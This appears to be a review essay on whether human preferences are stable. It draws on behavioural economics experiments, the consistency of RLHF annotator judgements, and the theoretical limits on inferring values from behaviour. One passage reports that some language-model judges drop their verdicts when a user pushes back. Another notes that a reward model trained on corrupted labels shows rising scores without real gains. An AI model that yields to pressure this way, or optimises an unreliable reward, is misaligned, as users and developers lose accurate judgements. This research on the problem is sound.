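The political scientist Philip Converse studied Americans who answered the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Many changed sides between interviews. On whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business, answers four years apart agreed about as well as answers two years apart. If people had been gradually changing their minds, we would expect the answers four years apart to agree less. In 1964 Converse showed that the answers fitted a simple model in which a small group had fixed opinions and everyone else answered as if tossing a coin. He called these random answers non-attitudes.

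People will even give opinions on things that do not exist. When George Bishop and colleagues asked people in Cincinnati about a fictitious "Public Affairs Act", about a third took a side. Far fewer did so when the interviewer first asked whether they had an opinion.

Christopher Achen objected in 1975 that vague questions can make a stable opinion look random. When he estimated the error from the questions and corrected for it, the underlying opinions looked very stable. In 2008 Stephen Ansolabehere and colleagues averaged each person's answers to many questions on the same topic, and the averages changed much less over time than single answers did. People may therefore have steady leanings on the role of government without having a settled answer to every question about it. A learner could infer the leaning from answers to many questions, but it would have weaker grounds for ranking two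 particular policies.

In 2005, Petter Johansson and colleagues tested a much shorter interval by showing 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asking which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed 13% of the swaps at the time, and at most 26% when the researchers counted suspicions reported later. Many justified their "choice" with details that only the rejected face had, such as earrings. The researchers called this choice blindness.

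Someone who fails to notice a swap may still have slightly preferred one stranger's face and forgotten which it was. But in a 2014 study by Johansson and colleagues, people chose between the same faces again, and those who had accepted a swap became more likely to choose the face they had first rejected. Believing that they had chosen a face seems to have made them like it more.

Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec found that people's valuations were partly arbitrary and partly orderly. In an experiment published in 2003, they asked business students to write down the last two digits of their social security number as a price in dollars. The students then said whether they would buy various products at that price, and stated the most they would pay for each. Students with numbers in the top fifth offered $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth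 offered $16. Yet almost all the students offered more for the keyboard than for a trackball, and more for a highly rated wine than for a lesser one.

Ariely and colleagues named this pattern coherent arbitrariness, because an irrelevant number affects the first valuation but later ones are consistent with it. Later experiments have often found weaker effects. Drew Fudenberg and colleagues reported very little anchoring in 2012, while a 2021 meta-analysis of 53 studies found a moderate effect on average. Where the effect occurs, someone's ranking of two wines is more reliable than a learner's estimate of how much money either is worth to her.

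### Gaps in a ranking

Forced choices cannot reveal a gap in someone's ranking. Philosophers use the small-improvement test to tell a gap from indifference. Suppose someone has no preference between a legal career and a musical one, and then the legal salary rises slightly. If she had been indifferent, she would now prefer law, so if she still has no preference, her ranking has a gap.

The test has two weaknesses. She may have a complete ranking but be unsure what it is, and a small raise would not remove her doubt. The test also works only if she can detect small differences equally well in both comparisons. She can easily see that one legal salary is higher than another, but she may not notice that the same raise makes law a better option than music.

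Several experiments test whether people have incomplete preferences by letting them avoid a choice. In 2006 Eric Danan and Anthony Ziegelmeyer let people pay a small fee to postpone choosing between a gamble and a sure amount. Someone who is indifferent between the two has no reason to pay. Enough people paid for the researchers to conclude that preferences were significantly incomplete. But people may also pay to postpone because they expect to know better later what they prefer.

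In a study published in 2022, Miguel Costa-Gomes and colleagues required some people to choose between real goods and let others defer the choice at a small cost. The choices people did make were more consistent when they could defer. Some of the inconsistency in other experiments may therefore come from forcing people to choose between options they cannot rank.

Other experiments let people leave the decision to chance. In a 2017 paper, Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva asked people the same questions three times in a row, after telling them about the repetition. A large majority gave different answers to at least some questions, and some paid for a coin toss to decide. Forgetting cannot explain the changed answers. A gap in people's rankings could, but so could a preference for hedging, which is compatible with a complete ranking.

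Elena Cettolin and Arno Riedl came closer to a small-improvement test in a 2019 paper. Participants chose between a bet with unknown odds and a series of bets whose known odds improved step by step, and they could let a random draw decide at any step. An indifferent person should choose the draw at one step at most, because any improvement in the known odds would make them prefer that bet. Many participants chose the draw at several neighbouring steps.

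The most direct method is to let people say that they cannot rank two options. Kirby Nielsen and Luca Rigotti did this with gambles. They estimated each participant's preferences from that person's rankings and paid according to those estimates, so that honest answers could earn money. About 40% of participants said at least once that they could not rank a pair, though they did so rarely. When participants had to choose, inconsistencies became more common. All of these experiments concern gambles or small purchases, which people can compare in money. People might more often be unable to rank careers or political systems, but nobody can run a paid experiment in which the participant has to live with the result.

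### Longer lists

Ranking becomes harder as the number of options grows. Ten options form 45 pairs, and 40 options form 780. Someone ranking a long list usually has to rely on a few of these comparisons and hope that the rest would be consistent with them.

To measure how often people fail to choose the best option, an experimenter needs to know which option is best. In an experiment published in 2011, Andrew Caplin, Mark Dean and Daniel Martin wrote each option as a sum in words, such as "four plus eight minus four", and paid participants the value of the option they chose, so the best option was the largest sum. With 10 options and short sums, people missed it 7% of the time. With 40 options and longer sums, they missed it 65% of the time. Most seemed to satisfice, as Herbert Simon had proposed. All the participants wanted more money, so a learner that took their choices as exact evidence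 of their values would have been wrong most of the time when the lists and sums were longest.

Large selections do not always discourage people from choosing. In 2000 Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper reported that 30% of shoppers who stopped at a display of six jams bought one, compared with 3% at a display of 24. But Benjamin Scheibehenne and colleagues' 2010 meta-analysis of 50 experiments on this question found an average effect close to zero. Even when people are willing to choose from a long list, they can choose badly.

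### Constructed or discovered preferences

Researchers have disagreed about how to interpret this evidence since the 1990s. In 1995 Slovic argued that people often have no complete ranking to consult, so when asked for a preference they construct one from whatever considerations the question brings to mind. In 1996 Plott proposed that people do have consistent preferences, which they discover through practice. On his account, people's first answers to an unfamiliar question are impulsive, and their true ranking emerges after they have made the decision several times with real consequences.

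A constructed preference can still contain information. In *Position*, which concerns the judgements used to train AI systems, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) give the example of someone who chooses A over B in 75% of contexts. They accept this as a weak preference that a learner can use. They distinguish it from a non-attitude, where choices vary but the person has no preference, and from answers that depend on the wording or the order of presentation.

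Plott's account predicts that anomalies will fade with practice, and some do. James Cox and David Grether found in 1996 that preference reversals largely disappeared when people bid for the bets in a repeated auction. But Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden reported in 2003 that people in repeated auctions moved their bids towards the previous market price, although that price held no information about what the goods were worth to them. An auction can therefore make people's answers more consistent by giving them all the same anchor, which would not help them discover what they already wanted.

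#### Consistency scores

Larger studies measure how close people come to having a single ranking. In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013) asked 1,182 Dutch adults to divide a budget between two accounts 25 times. A random draw with even odds determined which account paid out, and the exchange rate between the accounts changed every time. If a person's choices satisfy the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference, there is a utility function that all those choices maximise. The researchers scored how closely each person's choices met this condition.

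Suppose a participant has 100 tokens. When points in account X cost one token and points in Y cost two, she buys 20 in X and 40 in Y. When the prices are swapped, she buys 40 in X and 20 in Y. Each time, she spends all 100 tokens even though the other combination would have cost only 80. Her first decision therefore implies that she prefers the first combination, and her second implies the opposite. Shrinking both budgets to 80% removes the contradiction, so her score is 0.8, where 1 is perfect consistency.

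The average score in the Dutch study was about 0.88. Younger, richer and better-educated people were more consistent. Among people with similar incomes, education and occupations, a score one standard deviation higher went with 15–19% more household wealth. Choi and colleagues interpret the score as a measure of decision-making ability that also matters outside the laboratory. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025) tested this more directly by using scanner data to compare 1,055 consumers' experimental scores with their supermarket purchases. It found no correlation between consistency in the experiment's risky choices and consistency at the supermarket.

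High scores do not settle the dispute between Slovic and Plott. The students whose price for a keyboard depended on their social security number would look consistent in their later valuations, but they would have looked just as consistent if their numbers had been different. Choi and colleagues recognise a similar problem, that someone may follow a simple rule to get through a hard task. For example, a participant who always put the same number of points in both accounts would score 1, but we could not tell from her choices how much risk she would accept if she thought about it.

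#### Which choices people take back

Another way to find out why a person's choices are inconsistent is to show them the inconsistency. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, first offered 110 people, mostly students, six rules, including transitivity, that could make choices between lotteries for them. For comparison, they offered the reverse of each rule, such as "if you prefer A to B and B to C, you get C rather than A". About 85% accepted the standard rules, and about 10% accepted the reversed ones. Participants then made their own choices, and those who had accepted a rule broke it about as often as those who had not.

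Finally, the researchers showed participants each case where their choices broke a rule. Participants could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or do neither. The table gives the results for three of the rules and for all six. The rule on irrelevant alternatives requires that anyone who picks A from A, B and C also picks A from A and B. Independence is the expected-utility axiom. In the remaining responses, participants combined changes or made a change that still left a conflict.

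| Rule the person had accepted | Conflicts | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left it alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Transitivity, reversed | 22 | 0% | 50% | 23% |
| Irrelevant alternatives | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Irrelevant alternatives, reversed | 42 | 14% | 43% | 38% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Independence, reversed | 29 | 24% | 28% | 38% |
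| All six standard rules | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| All six reversed rules | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% |

Nielsen and Rehbeck interpret a revision as the person recognising a mistake in their earlier choice. In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) used a similar procedure with 596 Cornell students, who chose between hypothetical retirement investments. They found that the students' reconsidered choices were more consistent with almost all of the axioms tested.

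The results are stronger for some rules than for others. In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed Nielsen and Rehbeck's data one rule at a time. They found only two rules, transitivity and irrelevant alternatives, for which people were significantly more likely to change their choices to fit the standard rule than to fit its reverse. Some of the other comparisons were too small to be informative. For the rule that a person should make the same choice each time, 79% of conflicts led to changed choices, but the reversed rule produced only seven conflicts for comparison. The evidence of no difference is stronger for independence, because Nielsen and Rehbeck's own online experiment with 500 people also found none. Bayle and colleagues confirmed the original pattern for irrelevant alternatives in a new experiment with 451 people, though the effects were smaller.

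People may fail to revise because they reject a rule or because they do not see how it applies. Bayle and colleagues favour the second explanation for independence, because that rule involves gambles whose prizes are mixed from other gambles. They also cite Steven Humphrey and Nadia-Yasmine Kruse, who found that people kept violating independence after reading arguments for it. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) remarks that all these procedures involve some "education" or "preaching", so people who do revise may be learning a standard of consistency from the experiment.

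Most people seem to think they should correct violations of transitivity, at least. But a person who has chosen A over B, B over C and C over A can do so by reversing any one of the three choices, and each reversal puts a different option at the top. On Plott's account, only one of these corrections matches the ranking she had all along, while on Slovic's she may be deciding how to rank the options for the first time.

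## How consistent the judgements used to train AI systems are

If people sometimes form a preference only when asked for one, the judgements used to train language models may be as unstable as choices between gambles. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how the chipmaker NVIDIA collected such judgements. More than 6,400 annotators read conversations and compared two possible replies to the last message, with three to five annotators judging each pair. They chose a point on a six-step scale, from the first reply being much better to the second being much better, and gave a brief reason. They could reject both replies as invalid but could not call them equally good.

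### Agreement between annotators

Researchers often report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which allows for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Wang and colleagues report 0.89, using a version that penalises large disagreements more heavily. But they first removed a lot of disagreement by keeping only the three closest answers for each pair, and dropping the pair if even those were more than two points apart. Such processing can raise kappa considerably. *HelpSteer2* (2024), on an earlier dataset in the same series, reports a kappa for helpfulness ratings of 0.465 at first, and 0.706 after reviewers had checked every annotation at least twice.

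Other recent figures vary widely. *TaP* (2025) reports almost 80% agreement between people who could choose either answer or a tie. In *SocialArena* (2026), three annotators each chose one of four labels. All three agreed on 39% of items, two agreed on 53%, and all three differed on 8%. On average, two annotators therefore agreed about 57% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. *Omni-Reward* (2025) reports 0.701 on a statistic similar to kappa, but its annotation team discarded 15% of samples because annotators could not reach a consensus.

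Annotators can disagree even when they are careful. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) traces many disagreements to personal taste and to different views on how long an answer should be, how it should be organised, and whether the model should have refused. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that people often disagreed about answers to open-ended questions, where we would expect tastes to differ. A single reward model has trouble with such data. In early experiments for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), models trained on a mixture of opposite preferences tended to learn irrelevant cues, such as text format.

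High agreement can also be uninformative. In *PairPref* (2026), one annotator approved all 200 pairs of test items and another approved 199. They agreed 99.5% of the time, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0, because anyone who approved 199 pairs, even at random, would agree that often with someone who approved them all. The figures do not show whether either annotator could recognise a bad pair.

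Agreement also does not show what annotators were responding to. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) found that only 5.9% of annotators' written reasons mentioned style and 1.4% mentioned features related to flattery, although earlier research had found that both influence judgements. The paper attributes the low rates to its instructions to focus on substance, but annotators may also not have known what influenced them.

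### Asking the same annotator again

Few datasets contain repeated questions. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a test in which ten people judged 75 pairs of chatbot answers twice, three days apart. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of cases. The rate was 74% when they had at first called one answer much better, and 59% when they had called it slightly better. Some of the other judgements may have changed to "about the same", which was also an option, rather than to the opposite preference.

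If we ignore ties, someone who picks one particular answer 80% of the time would give the same answer twice 68% of the time. She picks that answer twice with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and the other answer twice with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Two annotators with identical values and this much independent noise would also agree 68% of the time, so agreement at that level does not show that annotators have different values.

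People may be more consistent when they judge a more specific property. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) asked annotators to rate the similarity of two answers on a five-point scale, then repeated 24 judgements with the answers in reverse order. Annotators gave the same score in 16 to 19 cases, depending on the kind of similarity, and the two scores never differed by more than one point.

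A judge can also give repeatable verdicts that depend on the order in which it sees the answers. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested language models that developers use in place of human annotators. Qwen 3 8B scored 0.992 out of 1 for repeatability on one benchmark, yet swapping the order of the two answers changed 19% of its verdicts there and 37% on another benchmark. Gemini 3.1 Pro was less affected, changing only 2–4% of its verdicts.

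### Four kinds of answer

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should check whether annotators' answers express preferences before deciding how to combine them. They distinguish between genuine preferences, constructed preferences, non-attitudes and measurement artifacts. Measurement artifacts are answers that reflect a fault in the procedure or a misreading of the task.

Four tests of consistency have been proposed: repeating a question later, rewording it, changing the order of presentation, and comparing answers to different questions about the same value. None of them detects when annotators understand a question differently. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, and both can be perfectly consistent.

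Ghafouri and colleagues applied the tests to two public datasets. PRISM contains people's ratings of language models' replies, and PluriHarms contains 100 people's ratings of how harmful various requests are. Both use scales of about 100 points.

In 136 of 683 pairs of nearly identical exchanges from PRISM (20%), the same person had rated the two exchanges at least 15 points apart. In 44 of those 136 pairs, the prompt, the reply and the model were exactly the same. A wider search gives 55% of about 44,000 pairs, so the estimate depends heavily on which pairs are included.

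| Kind of answer | Cases | Example, with one annotator's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A friendly reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 | A reply that only repeated the user's question: 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection is a good person: 63 and 85 |

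The table covers only inconsistent ratings, so it does not show that most ratings are non-attitudes. The researchers also relied on their own judgement to classify these ratings, so the causes they assigned are partly guesses. For example, they classified all 18 cases involving greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes, largely because they could not imagine a stable preference about such exchanges.

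PluriHarms compared annotators' ratings of three pairs of requests that one researcher judged to differ only in wording. Annotators rated the two requests in a pair within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help with overriding a reactor's safety systems and 0 to a differently worded version. Gaps of more than 30 points were common for the two technical pairs (22% and 24%) but not for a pair about the education of bank executives (5%). Some annotators may not have understood the technical wording, in which case their ratings are weak evidence of how stable their values are.

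The best-known result in PluriHarms is that removing inconsistent annotators flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and shifts mean ratings by 13.2 points, though both figures need qualifying.

Ghafouri and colleagues measured inconsistency by comparing how much an annotator's ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy, with how much they varied across a random selection of the same annotator's ratings. Because this measure does not use repeated questions, an annotator who carefully distinguishes mild privacy violations from serious ones will look less consistent than one who rates them all the same.

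The more consistent half of annotators rated requests 13.2 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half, so removing the less consistent half would raise the overall mean by only about 6.6 points. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret the difference as evidence that inconsistency is biased towards leniency. But the scale may explain part of it, because someone who rates most harmful requests near 100 has little room to vary.

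The flipped verdicts come from simulated panels of five annotators. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, panels from the more consistent half reached a different verdict on 17 prompts, and panels from the less consistent half on 11. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so the 18.6% seems to combine the two counts. Removing the less consistent half would by itself flip about 11% of verdicts. That is still a substantial effect, but we can't tell from it which verdicts are right. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether filtering would improve reward models.

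They also concede that many judgements used in RLHF are probably sound, especially where one answer is clearly better. Even in PluriHarms, most annotators' ratings varied less within a theme than a random selection would. They are mainly concerned with questions about harm, political neutrality or emotional support, where people may have no settled view.

### Swapping people's choices

The preprint *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) adapted the choice-blindness experiment with photographs to AI training. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of chatbot replies. After four of these choices, participants saw the reply they had rejected, presented as the one they had selected, and were asked to explain why they had chosen it. They noticed 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 participants noticed none.

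Language models then sorted the explanations by which reply they seemed to describe, and Wu reports checking the results by hand. In 21% of swapped trials, people defended the reply they had rejected. In 34.5%, their reasons still matched the reply they had chosen, although they did not report a swap. In another 35.5%, the explanations were too vague to match to either reply, such as "Good response. I like it".

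The 34.5% suggests that many people had a reason for their choice and still remembered it. As with the photographs of faces, failing to notice the swap does not prove that the first choice was arbitrary. To find out, a researcher would have to offer the same choice again, which Wu leaves for future work.

Participants made their choices before the swaps, and an ordinary RLHF project would have stored those choices, so the 91% figure for unnoticed swaps is not an error rate for training data. The study is also small and has a single author. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, which is more relevant here, though some of that disagreement may reflect differences in taste.

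Wu also tested 15 language models as judges by calmly telling each one that it had preferred the reply it had rejected. Nine accepted this at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it 4% to 33% of the time. In a second test, the user correctly stated the model's choice but said that the other reply was much better and asked it to reconsider. About half of the 13 models with usable results switched at least 91.4% of the time. Replacing human annotators with these models would have made the judgements more repeatable but easy for a user to overturn.

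### Swapping the labels

In a third experiment, Wu trained reward models on about 160,000 comparisons after reversing a random share of the labels. For a model with 86 million parameters, reversing 16.3% of the labels halved the reward signal, which is the average difference between the scores of the preferred and rejected replies. For a model with 2 billion parameters, reversing 32.6% halved it. The table gives results for the smaller model. Accuracy is the share of separate test comparisons in which the model ranked the replies in the same order as the human label.

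| Labels reversed | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) | Pairs the model ranked differently than with the original labels |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 11% |
| 30% | 4.5 | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 | 44% |

The Bradley–Terry formula explains why the signal can shrink so much while accuracy hardly changes. Suppose annotators prefer A to B 80% of the time. With β = 1, the scores of A and B differ by ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. If 20% of labels are then reversed at random, A wins 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of comparisons, and the difference almost halves, to 0.75, but A still scores higher.

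Smaller differences in scores are harmless if the order of replies stays the same, but some rankings changed. At 10% corruption, the model ranked about one pair in nine differently from the original model, yet its accuracy barely changed. About as many rankings switched to agreeing with the test labels as switched to disagreeing, partly because the original model agreed with only about two thirds of those labels.

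Wu then used the smaller reward models to choose the best of up to 64 replies to each of 200 prompts, and scored the chosen replies with the model trained on the original labels. At 50% corruption, this was no better than picking replies at random, because labels reversed half the time contain no information about preferences. But the corrupted model's own scores still rose with the number of replies available, so a developer who watched only those scores would have seen apparent progress.

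Reversing the 30% of labels with the smallest difference between options, according to the original model, did far more damage than reversing the 30% with the largest. People are also least consistent about close comparisons. But Wu reversed every label in the chosen group, while an annotator who guesses will get about half right.

### Why averaging does not remove shared bias

Wu's random reversals resemble independent errors, which average out over many labels, unlike a bias that annotators share.

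Suppose 52% of annotators would prefer reply A to reply B on its merits, but a shared liking for long replies lowers this to 49%. With 100 answers, chance typically moves the observed share by about 5 percentage points, so either reply could get the majority. With 10,000 answers, this falls to about half a point, so B will almost certainly get the majority.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) gives a hypothetical example. If 20% of annotations come from people under strain, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose a certain kind of reply, the overall share of choices going to that kind of reply rises by 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.03, or 3 percentage points. Hiring more annotators under the same conditions doesn't reduce this shift.

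Shared conditions can also make annotators' errors similar, which reduces how much each extra person adds. The effective number of independent annotators is

N / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

where N is the total number, n is the number in each group that works under the same conditions, and ρ is the correlation between members of a group. With 1,000 annotators in groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, the result is only about 48. Nobody has measured this correlation for RLHF annotators.

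A small bias in the labels can have a larger effect on the finished model. If the share of labels favouring one reply rises from 50% to 53%, that reply's score relative to the other rises by only 0.12. Reinforcement learning then trains the model towards higher-scoring replies, with a penalty, weighted by λ, for moving away from the original model. In the ideal case, this training multiplies the odds of the favoured reply by exp(0.12/λ). With an illustrative λ of 0.1, the odds more than triple.

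Agreement statistics cannot detect a bias that annotators share, and such a bias may raise measured agreement. Wang and colleagues noticed that annotators from one contractor gave stronger verdicts than those from another. They suggest the first contractor may have trained its annotators to do so, but the two groups also judged different kinds of prompts.

### Repeating, rewording and allowing no preference

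Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each annotator's questions, with at least 20 other questions in between. In their example, 500 repeated questions add only $250 to a $5,000 project, and they would provide evidence that most datasets now lack. Repeats work better for measuring the consistency of a whole dataset than for judging individual annotators. They suggest 15 to 20 repeats per person, but even with 20, someone whose true consistency is 70% could easily score anywhere from 50% to 90%. A developer who dismissed everyone with a low score would therefore lose some good annotators.

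One suggested way to find questions where wording matters is to write a second version of 10–15% of items and give each version to different annotators. It is hard to write two versions that mean the same thing. For example, asking whether a reply is "accurate and complete" instead of "accurate" adds a second criterion, so annotators could reasonably answer differently.

Letting annotators express no preference would prevent some answers that they give only because the form requires one. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* offered the option "about the same", and people chose it for 148 of 821 judgements. But a tie does not show whether someone values both items equally or cannot rank them, and some annotators may choose it to save effort. Developers may also discard the information. Wang and colleagues left pairs out of reward-model training when the average verdict rounded to zero.

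An annotator who always prefers longer replies would pass the repetition and rewording tests. The tests can therefore detect non-attitudes and unstable preferences, but not a steady bias. To lower β for biased comparisons, developers need some way to recognise them. If developers respond to inconsistency by dropping contested questions, their data will be more consistent but will contain less evidence about the issues on which people's values differ.

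### Auditing working conditions

In a framework published in July 2026 and revised in September, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose examining annotators' working conditions as one possible source of shared bias. They hypothesise that prolonged strain, for example from reading about abuse or self-harm, leads annotators to favour replies that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support. A model trained on these annotators' choices might then offer the same kind of support to users in distress.

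They make five predictions. Annotators' preference for such replies should grow with their exposure to distressing material. Affected models should show the pattern mainly when users are distressed or lonely, and should spend more of each reply on validation before suggesting what to do. These models should also favour offering support over refusing when it is unclear which is safer. Models trained by annotators in different conditions should differ most on emotional subjects.

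This is a research plan with no results yet. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say they have no direct evidence that strain has changed preference labels. The evidence they cite about working conditions comes mostly from content moderation and safety labelling, and they don't know how often the same people also compare chatbot replies.

Outsiders could test most of the predictions on public models, but the results would be weak evidence about the cause because a company might, for instance, have made its chatbot more comforting on purpose. The most direct test would be to follow individual annotators over time and check whether their preferences change after distressing work. That requires records of who judged what and when, which companies rarely release. Researchers would also have to separate the effect of strain from the effect of changes in the material being judged.

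## Why behaviour alone cannot separate values from mistakes

If annotators consistently prefer comforting replies, a developer has to decide whether the annotators value comfort or share a bias. Every regular pattern in behaviour raises the same question. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that a learner cannot answer it from behaviour alone, however much behaviour it observes, and that preferring simple explanations does not help.

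### Any values fit any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann treat a person's policy π, her reward function R and the human model h, which they call a planner, as separate objects. The human model turns the reward function into the policy, so it contains her skills, biases and limits. A pair (h, R) is compatible with her behaviour if

h(R) = π

If a learner already has a person's whole policy and an accurate model of how the world works, it can predict everything she will do, so watching her for longer would add no information. Her policy depends on both her values and her mistakes, and the learner still cannot work out both from the policy alone.

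"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" proves that for every policy π and every reward function, some model of how humans turn values into behaviour produces π from that reward function. The proof uses a model that returns π whatever reward function it is given. A person who fit this model would act the same way whether she loved or hated the results. If a designer fixes the human model in advance, behaviour does constrain the values, but the values the learner infers then depend partly on which model the designer chose.

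The same gap appears in Bayes' rule. The probability of the behaviour given a reward function is an average over human models:

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, h) × P(h)

The learner cannot compute this without P(h), which is how plausible each human model was before it saw any behaviour.

A system that acts on the wrong values can have high regret, which is the gap between its expected return and the best possible one, both measured by the person's real reward function. In 2017 Tom Everitt and colleagues proved that for every policy, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible for any policy and reward function.

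Let R be the reward function with the largest gap, M, between its best and worst policies. Suppose the system's policy falls short of the best by x under R, so its regret is x. If we reverse the sign of every reward, the worst policy becomes the best, and the system's regret is M − x. Either x or M − x must be at least M/2. For example, if the system must choose between two options, one worth 1 and the other −1, M is 2. Picking either option risks a regret of 2, while tossing a coin gives an expected regret of 1. This bounds only the worst case, so we can't infer from it how badly such a system would usually do.

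### What more observation can settle

Ordinary IRL is also ambiguous, even when the person makes no mistakes. The choice of scale is harmless. A more troublesome case starts with an arbitrary number Φ for each state:

R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + Φ(s) − γ × E[Φ(s′)]

Here s′ is the next state and γ is the discount factor. Under R′ she gains the number for each state she leaves and loses the discounted number for the state she reaches. Over a long journey these amounts cancel out, except for the number for her starting state, which she cannot change, so R and R′ lead to the same choices. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) presents a theorem that, for a form of noisy choice in one known environment, behaviour determines the reward function only up to terms of this kind, however rich the data.

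Observing a person in different environments can reduce this ambiguity, because the extra terms cancel only in the environment they were designed for. If a woman always takes the stairs, she may enjoy the exercise or hate waiting for a slow lift. An observer can find out which by watching her in a building with a fast lift. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists extra environments among the things that help narrow down a reward function.

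But the second building helps only if the observer assumes that she chooses reasonably well. If she takes the stairs there too, she may like exercise, or she may dislike it and be acting out of habit. A human model in which her actions don't depend on her reward function fits her behaviour in every building.

### Four explanations of one cigarette

Suppose a woman lights a cigarette. At least four combinations of values and human model predict this.

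| Her values | Human model | How a system could help her |
|---|---|---|
| She likes smoking | She chooses the better option | Keep cigarettes in stock |
| She dislikes smoking | She always chooses the worse option | Keep cigarettes away from her |
| She has no preference | She acts by habit | Neither supply nor remove them |
| She wants to stop | She gives in to temptation | Help her to stop |

Under hyperbolic discounting, for example, a smoker may plan not to smoke but change her mind once the cigarette is in her hand. Temptation can therefore also explain why she throws away a packet one week and buys another the next.

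If she does throw a packet away, an observer who thinks she simply likes smoking can keep that explanation by adding that she also likes throwing packets away on certain days. One who thinks she always chooses the worse option can add that on those days she hates throwing packets away even more than keeping them. One who explains her behaviour by habit can add another habit to the list. No behaviour can rule out explanations that an observer may revise in this way. The revised explanations look contrived, so it is natural to hope that a preference for simplicity would exclude them.

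### Why simplicity does not decide

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something. A common prior based on this measure halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit of program length.

They then construct three pairs directly from the policy, with no insight into the person. They call these pairs degenerate.

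- The reward is zero everywhere, and the human model returns π whatever the reward.
- The reward is 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else, and the human model picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The reward is −1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else, and the human model picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

These pairs apply the habit, liking and dislike explanations to everything she ever does. They are nearly as simple as any compatible pair can be, because two short programs can turn the simplest compatible pair into a degenerate one. The first applies the simplest pair's human model to its reward function, which gives the policy, and the second turns the policy into a degenerate pair. If the simplest pair takes a million bits to describe and the two programs take 300 in total, each degenerate pair takes at most 1,000,300.

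Preferring simpler explanations also doesn't rule out the reverse of a person's values. Suppose a learner has found an accurate account of the woman's values and biases. It can reverse the sign of every reward and add a step to the human model that reverses the signs back before she plans. The new account predicts the same behaviour and is longer by little more than two minus signs, but it describes her as wanting the opposite of everything she actually wants.

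Small differences in length still matter, because under the halving rule a pair whose description is ten bits shorter is about a thousand times as likely. But the sensible pair need not have the shorter description, and which pair does can depend on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the program for the sensible pair is the single character "0" and every other pair needs a very long program. Switching between two given languages changes a pair's complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, but that number depends on the languages and has no upper limit.

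Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their claims to "reasonable" languages, in which short programs can carry out the conversions above. They acknowledge that deciding which languages are reasonable is a long-standing open problem. Designing a language that makes the sensible pair short would still require a judgement about the person, because the designer would have to know the sensible pair already.

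Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting running time does not exclude the habit pair, which runs about as fast as the policy itself. Limiting the complexity of only the reward function or only the human model does not help, because each degenerate pair makes one of them trivial. Requiring the two to be equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but a learner could still meet this requirement by using one degenerate pair in some situations and another in the rest.

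These extensions are sketches. In a note introducing Armstrong's informal version of the argument, Rohin Shah observes that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity. He thinks it suggests, but does not establish, that the penalties machine learning engineers use to favour simple models would also fail.

### Which steps are proved

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| Any reward function fits any policy under some human model | Proved |
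| Every policy risks at least half the worst-case regret | Proved by Everitt and colleagues |
| The three degenerate pairs fit the policy | Proved |
| The degenerate pairs are among the simplest that fit | Proved for "reasonable" languages; informal argument that ordinary languages are reasonable |
| The reversed pair is about as simple as the original | Proved for "reasonable" languages; same informal argument |
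| The sensible pair is clearly more complex than the degenerate ones | Conjecture |

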